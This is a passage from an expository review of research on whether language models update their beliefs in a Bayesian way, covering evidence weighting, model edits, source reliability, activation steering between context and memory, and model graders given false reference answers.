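One way to test a model's update without knowing the truth is to compare it with the update the model's own probabilities imply. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with short texts about topics such as favorite novelists. They measured how far the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" shifted a model's odds between Jane Austen and William Shakespeare. They compared this with the shift Bayes' theorem requires, which they got from the ratio of the probabilities the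 model assigned to that sentence after each name.

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between a model's actual shifts in belief and the shifts Bayes' rule requires, both measured in log odds. It rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters.

Every model tested shifted too little, even when its shifts correlated highly with the required ones. That Qwen2.5 model shifted only 0.48 units for each unit required. In the Manchester example, the same shortfall would turn a likelihood ratio of 4 into about 2 and leave Manchester at 0.82 instead of 0.69. Imran and colleagues suspect that the shifts were too small partly because their evidence sentences were improbable pieces of text. They tested only base models, so chatbots may behave differently.

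*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models to state their probabilities in words on uncertain questions, such as how a conversation would end. A model's stated answer typically differed from the one its other estimates implied by 0.20 for GPT-4o mini, 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion generally increased the error when a model had already moved too far, but usually reduced it when the model had moved too little, because the opinion then happened to push it in the right direction.

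This error measure can count a sensible shift toward a well-informed user as an error. Atwell and colleagues argue that a user's opinion is a kind of evidence, but they calculate the correct answer without it. Their other measure is fairer because it compares the user's opinion with the same opinion from a named stranger. Attributing the opinion to the user multiplied the odds by only about 1.08 for GPT-4o mini, but by 3.2 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

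A model's updates can also be consistent but unreasonable. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats psychology experiments with GPT-4o and Claude. In one experiment, 99.0% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 95.6% of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the model assigned the evidence zero probability under one of the hypotheses. Bayes' theorem then requires complete certainty. Similarly, a model that treated every web page as infallible could accept them all and still pass a consistency test.

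### Evidence with a known weight

Coin tosses avoid this problem because the correct update is known. Suppose one observer has seen one head in two tosses and another has seen 20 heads in 40. If both started with no idea how biased the coin was, both now give heads a probability of 0.50. If each then sees 12 heads in 16 more tosses, the first should raise the estimate to 0.70 and the second only to 0.57, because the second observer's original estimate was based on more tosses.

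In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight models give earlier evidence when they receive more. They told models about 64 tosses, added 16 new ones and calculated how many new tosses the original 64 counted for. The correct figure is 64. Across nine open models, the figure ranged from 20 to 53 when the prompt listed every toss, and from 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

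Reasoning before answering mostly fixed this. When three of the models wrote down the counts first, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether the tosses were presented as a list or as totals. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the totals only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

This matters in long conversations, where software may replace earlier messages with a summary. The summary can leave the model's current answer unchanged but make it much easier or harder to change later. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that long interactions are also a problem in games, where models' updates become less Bayesian as play goes on.

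Developers can also train models to update better, but they have to choose what to reward. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend flights to a user whose preferences they must infer. One version of Gemma 2 had learned from the user's actual choices, and another from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong. The first agreed with the ideal assistant 69% of the time and the second 84%. The second had an advantage on this measure because it had learned from that assistant, but the result also shows that learning the right answers is different from learning to draw the right conclusions from limited evidence.

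*ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) rewards correct answers, whereas earlier methods pushed models toward the context or toward memory. It trains on conflicts between documents as well as conflicts with the model's memory, and gives extra practice on whichever kind is producing the weaker learning signal. On conflicts with memory, a Qwen2.5 model trained with *ReCon* scored 83 out of 100, compared with 74 for standard reinforcement learning. However, the reward depends only on the outcome, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer.

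### Weight edits and an ideal reasoner

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) applied the Bayesian standard to weight edits. They trained a small, 83-million-parameter model on artificial sentences about people and places. Because they had written the rules that generated the sentences, they could calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude from the same text plus the edit.

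In one example, an edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. In the experiment's artificial world, where someone studied affects their likely occupation, so the edit should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model gave the new place of study but didn't change its answer about her occupation.

The model gave the ideal reasoner's answer to the edited question 100% of the time. When the edit should also have changed the answer to a connected question, the model answered it correctly only 1% of the time. It also failed to identify as true a sentence that it now completed correctly.

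The 1% figure probably overstates how badly an editing method would do on real facts. The ideal reasoner predicts a person's occupation entirely from where they studied, but in real life a new detail about a film producer's education would be a poor reason to think she was a politician. Hase and colleagues also tested only one editing method on a very small model. Still, the finding agrees with the poor results on consequence questions in the earlier section on edits.

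Most edits don't provide enough information for even an ideal reasoner to determine how much to update. Hase and colleagues point out that an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes with no source or supporting evidence. Bayes' theorem doesn't determine how far the model should move unless the edit is given a weight, so they had to choose one for each edit, in some cases treating it as 1,000 observations.

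### When nobody knows how reliable the source is

The same objection applies to documents in a prompt. The example gave the web page about Leeds a likelihood ratio of 4, but real pages don't come with one. A source's reliability also varies by subject, which *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes as a basic limitation of giving each source a single rating. Hase and colleagues note that two reasoners with different background beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

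One reply is that a model doesn't need an exact figure for a source's reliability. If the model starts with 0.90 confidence in its answer, it should switch only when the source is more than nine times as likely to make its claim if the claim is true as if it is false. Judging whether a medical reference book passes that threshold is easier than calculating its exact reliability. When the model can't tell whether a source passes, it can report both claims and explain why it is unsure.

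Another reply is that models should at least give more weight to more reliable sources, a standard that requires only a ranking of sources by reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested this with 132 news sites that other researchers had rated for reliability. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that one of the sites had given a particular figure, and asked again. The models did little better than chance at changing their answers more for reliable sites than for unreliable ones, and a site's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability. Newer and larger models were no better. Simple instructions helped, such as telling the model to rate the site's reliability first.

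This is good evidence that models pay little attention to the source, but general ratings of news sites may be a poor guide to how reliable the sites are on some of the questions. For example, the quality of a site's political coverage is weak evidence of whether it has the right teacher-to-pupil ratio for Angola in 1984.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also expect a model never to change a correct answer when given a false claim. A survey of 299 American users supported this rule, but following it perfectly would require already knowing which of the model's answers are correct. Under the more achievable Bayesian standard, a model should become less confident in its answer when a credible source disagrees.

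Models make poor use of a source's reliability even when the prompt states it. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose, as they should, but *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) finds that the effect can be far too small. On questions with four options, raising a source's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of its answer by about 360. It multiplied them by 4.3 in a Qwen model and 1.5 in a Gemma model. Both models moved toward the source's answer even when its stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than guessing.

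Li and colleagues gave six models a prediction about coin tosses from a source with a stated accuracy of 95% or 55%. A model should give the 55% source less weight from the start and drop that source's prediction once enough tosses contradict it, but only Qwen3-32B did both.

### Making the model follow the instruction

When the user says which source to use, it is clear which answer they want. Minder and colleagues tested whether models can follow such instructions by asking each question twice with the same false context, once with an instruction to use only the context and once with an instruction to ignore it. Their measure, pair accuracy, is the share of questions for which both answers are right. A model that always follows the context has a pair accuracy of 0%, even though its context-following rate is 100%.

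After training on this task, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 reached pair accuracies of 85% to 95%. Llama reached about 88% without that training when given ten worked examples in the prompt.

The researchers then looked for the part of the network that controls the choice. In Llama, they found a single direction, u, in the numbers the network computes at layer 16. They could replace the model's own value along that direction with one they chose:

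new state = old state − (old state · u)u + cu

Setting c to 6 made the model answer from the context, and setting it to −6 made it answer from memory. Setting c this way gave the trained model a pair accuracy of 83% without a written instruction, compared with 95% when it had the instruction. In the ordinary chat version of Llama, which had not been trained on the task, the same direction gave a pair accuracy of 73%, well above what written instructions achieved.

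The models did worse when they had to reason from the context instead of copying from it. For example, if the context states that 5 = 9, the answer to (5 + 1)/2 should change from 3 to 5. Like the proxy-model steering described earlier, this method only changes which source the model uses. Someone still has to decide which source the model should use, so the method handles a request for the model's own view much better than a false document.

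### Models that grade answers

When a model grades another model's answer against a reference answer, its own answer to the question shouldn't affect the grade. *Judging Against the Reference* tests this by replacing correct references with false ones and checking whether 13 graders still mark an answer as correct when it matches the reference. The table shows the accuracy of four graders on science questions with the correct references and with the false ones.

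| Grader | Random false reference | Plausible false reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% to 49.8% | 99.1% to 77.1% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% to 95.3% | 99.4% to 98.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% to 49.3% | 91.7% to 72.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% to 85.2% | 99.2% to 95.7% |

Half of the answers matched the reference, so a grader that rejected every answer would score 50%. GPT-4o scored no higher than that when given random references. The graders' most common mistake was rejecting answers that matched the false reference.

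The graders' prior knowledge seems to cause the drop in accuracy. When the new reference matched the answer a grader would already have given, the grader's accuracy hardly changed. The drop was also smaller for facts that change quickly. This is reassuring because those are the facts for which a correct reference is most likely to be newer than the grader's training data.

Changing the prompt helped only partly. More direct instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on random references from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66. With plausible references, step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop from 22 points to 18. The reasoning version of Qwen3 did much better than the ordinary one, so training a model to reason may help more than asking it to.

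A grader that always follows the reference will mark correct answers wrong whenever the reference is mistaken. Developers could ask the grader to judge both whether the answer matches the reference and whether the reference itself looks wrong. The first judgment would determine the grade, and a person could check the references the grader flagged.
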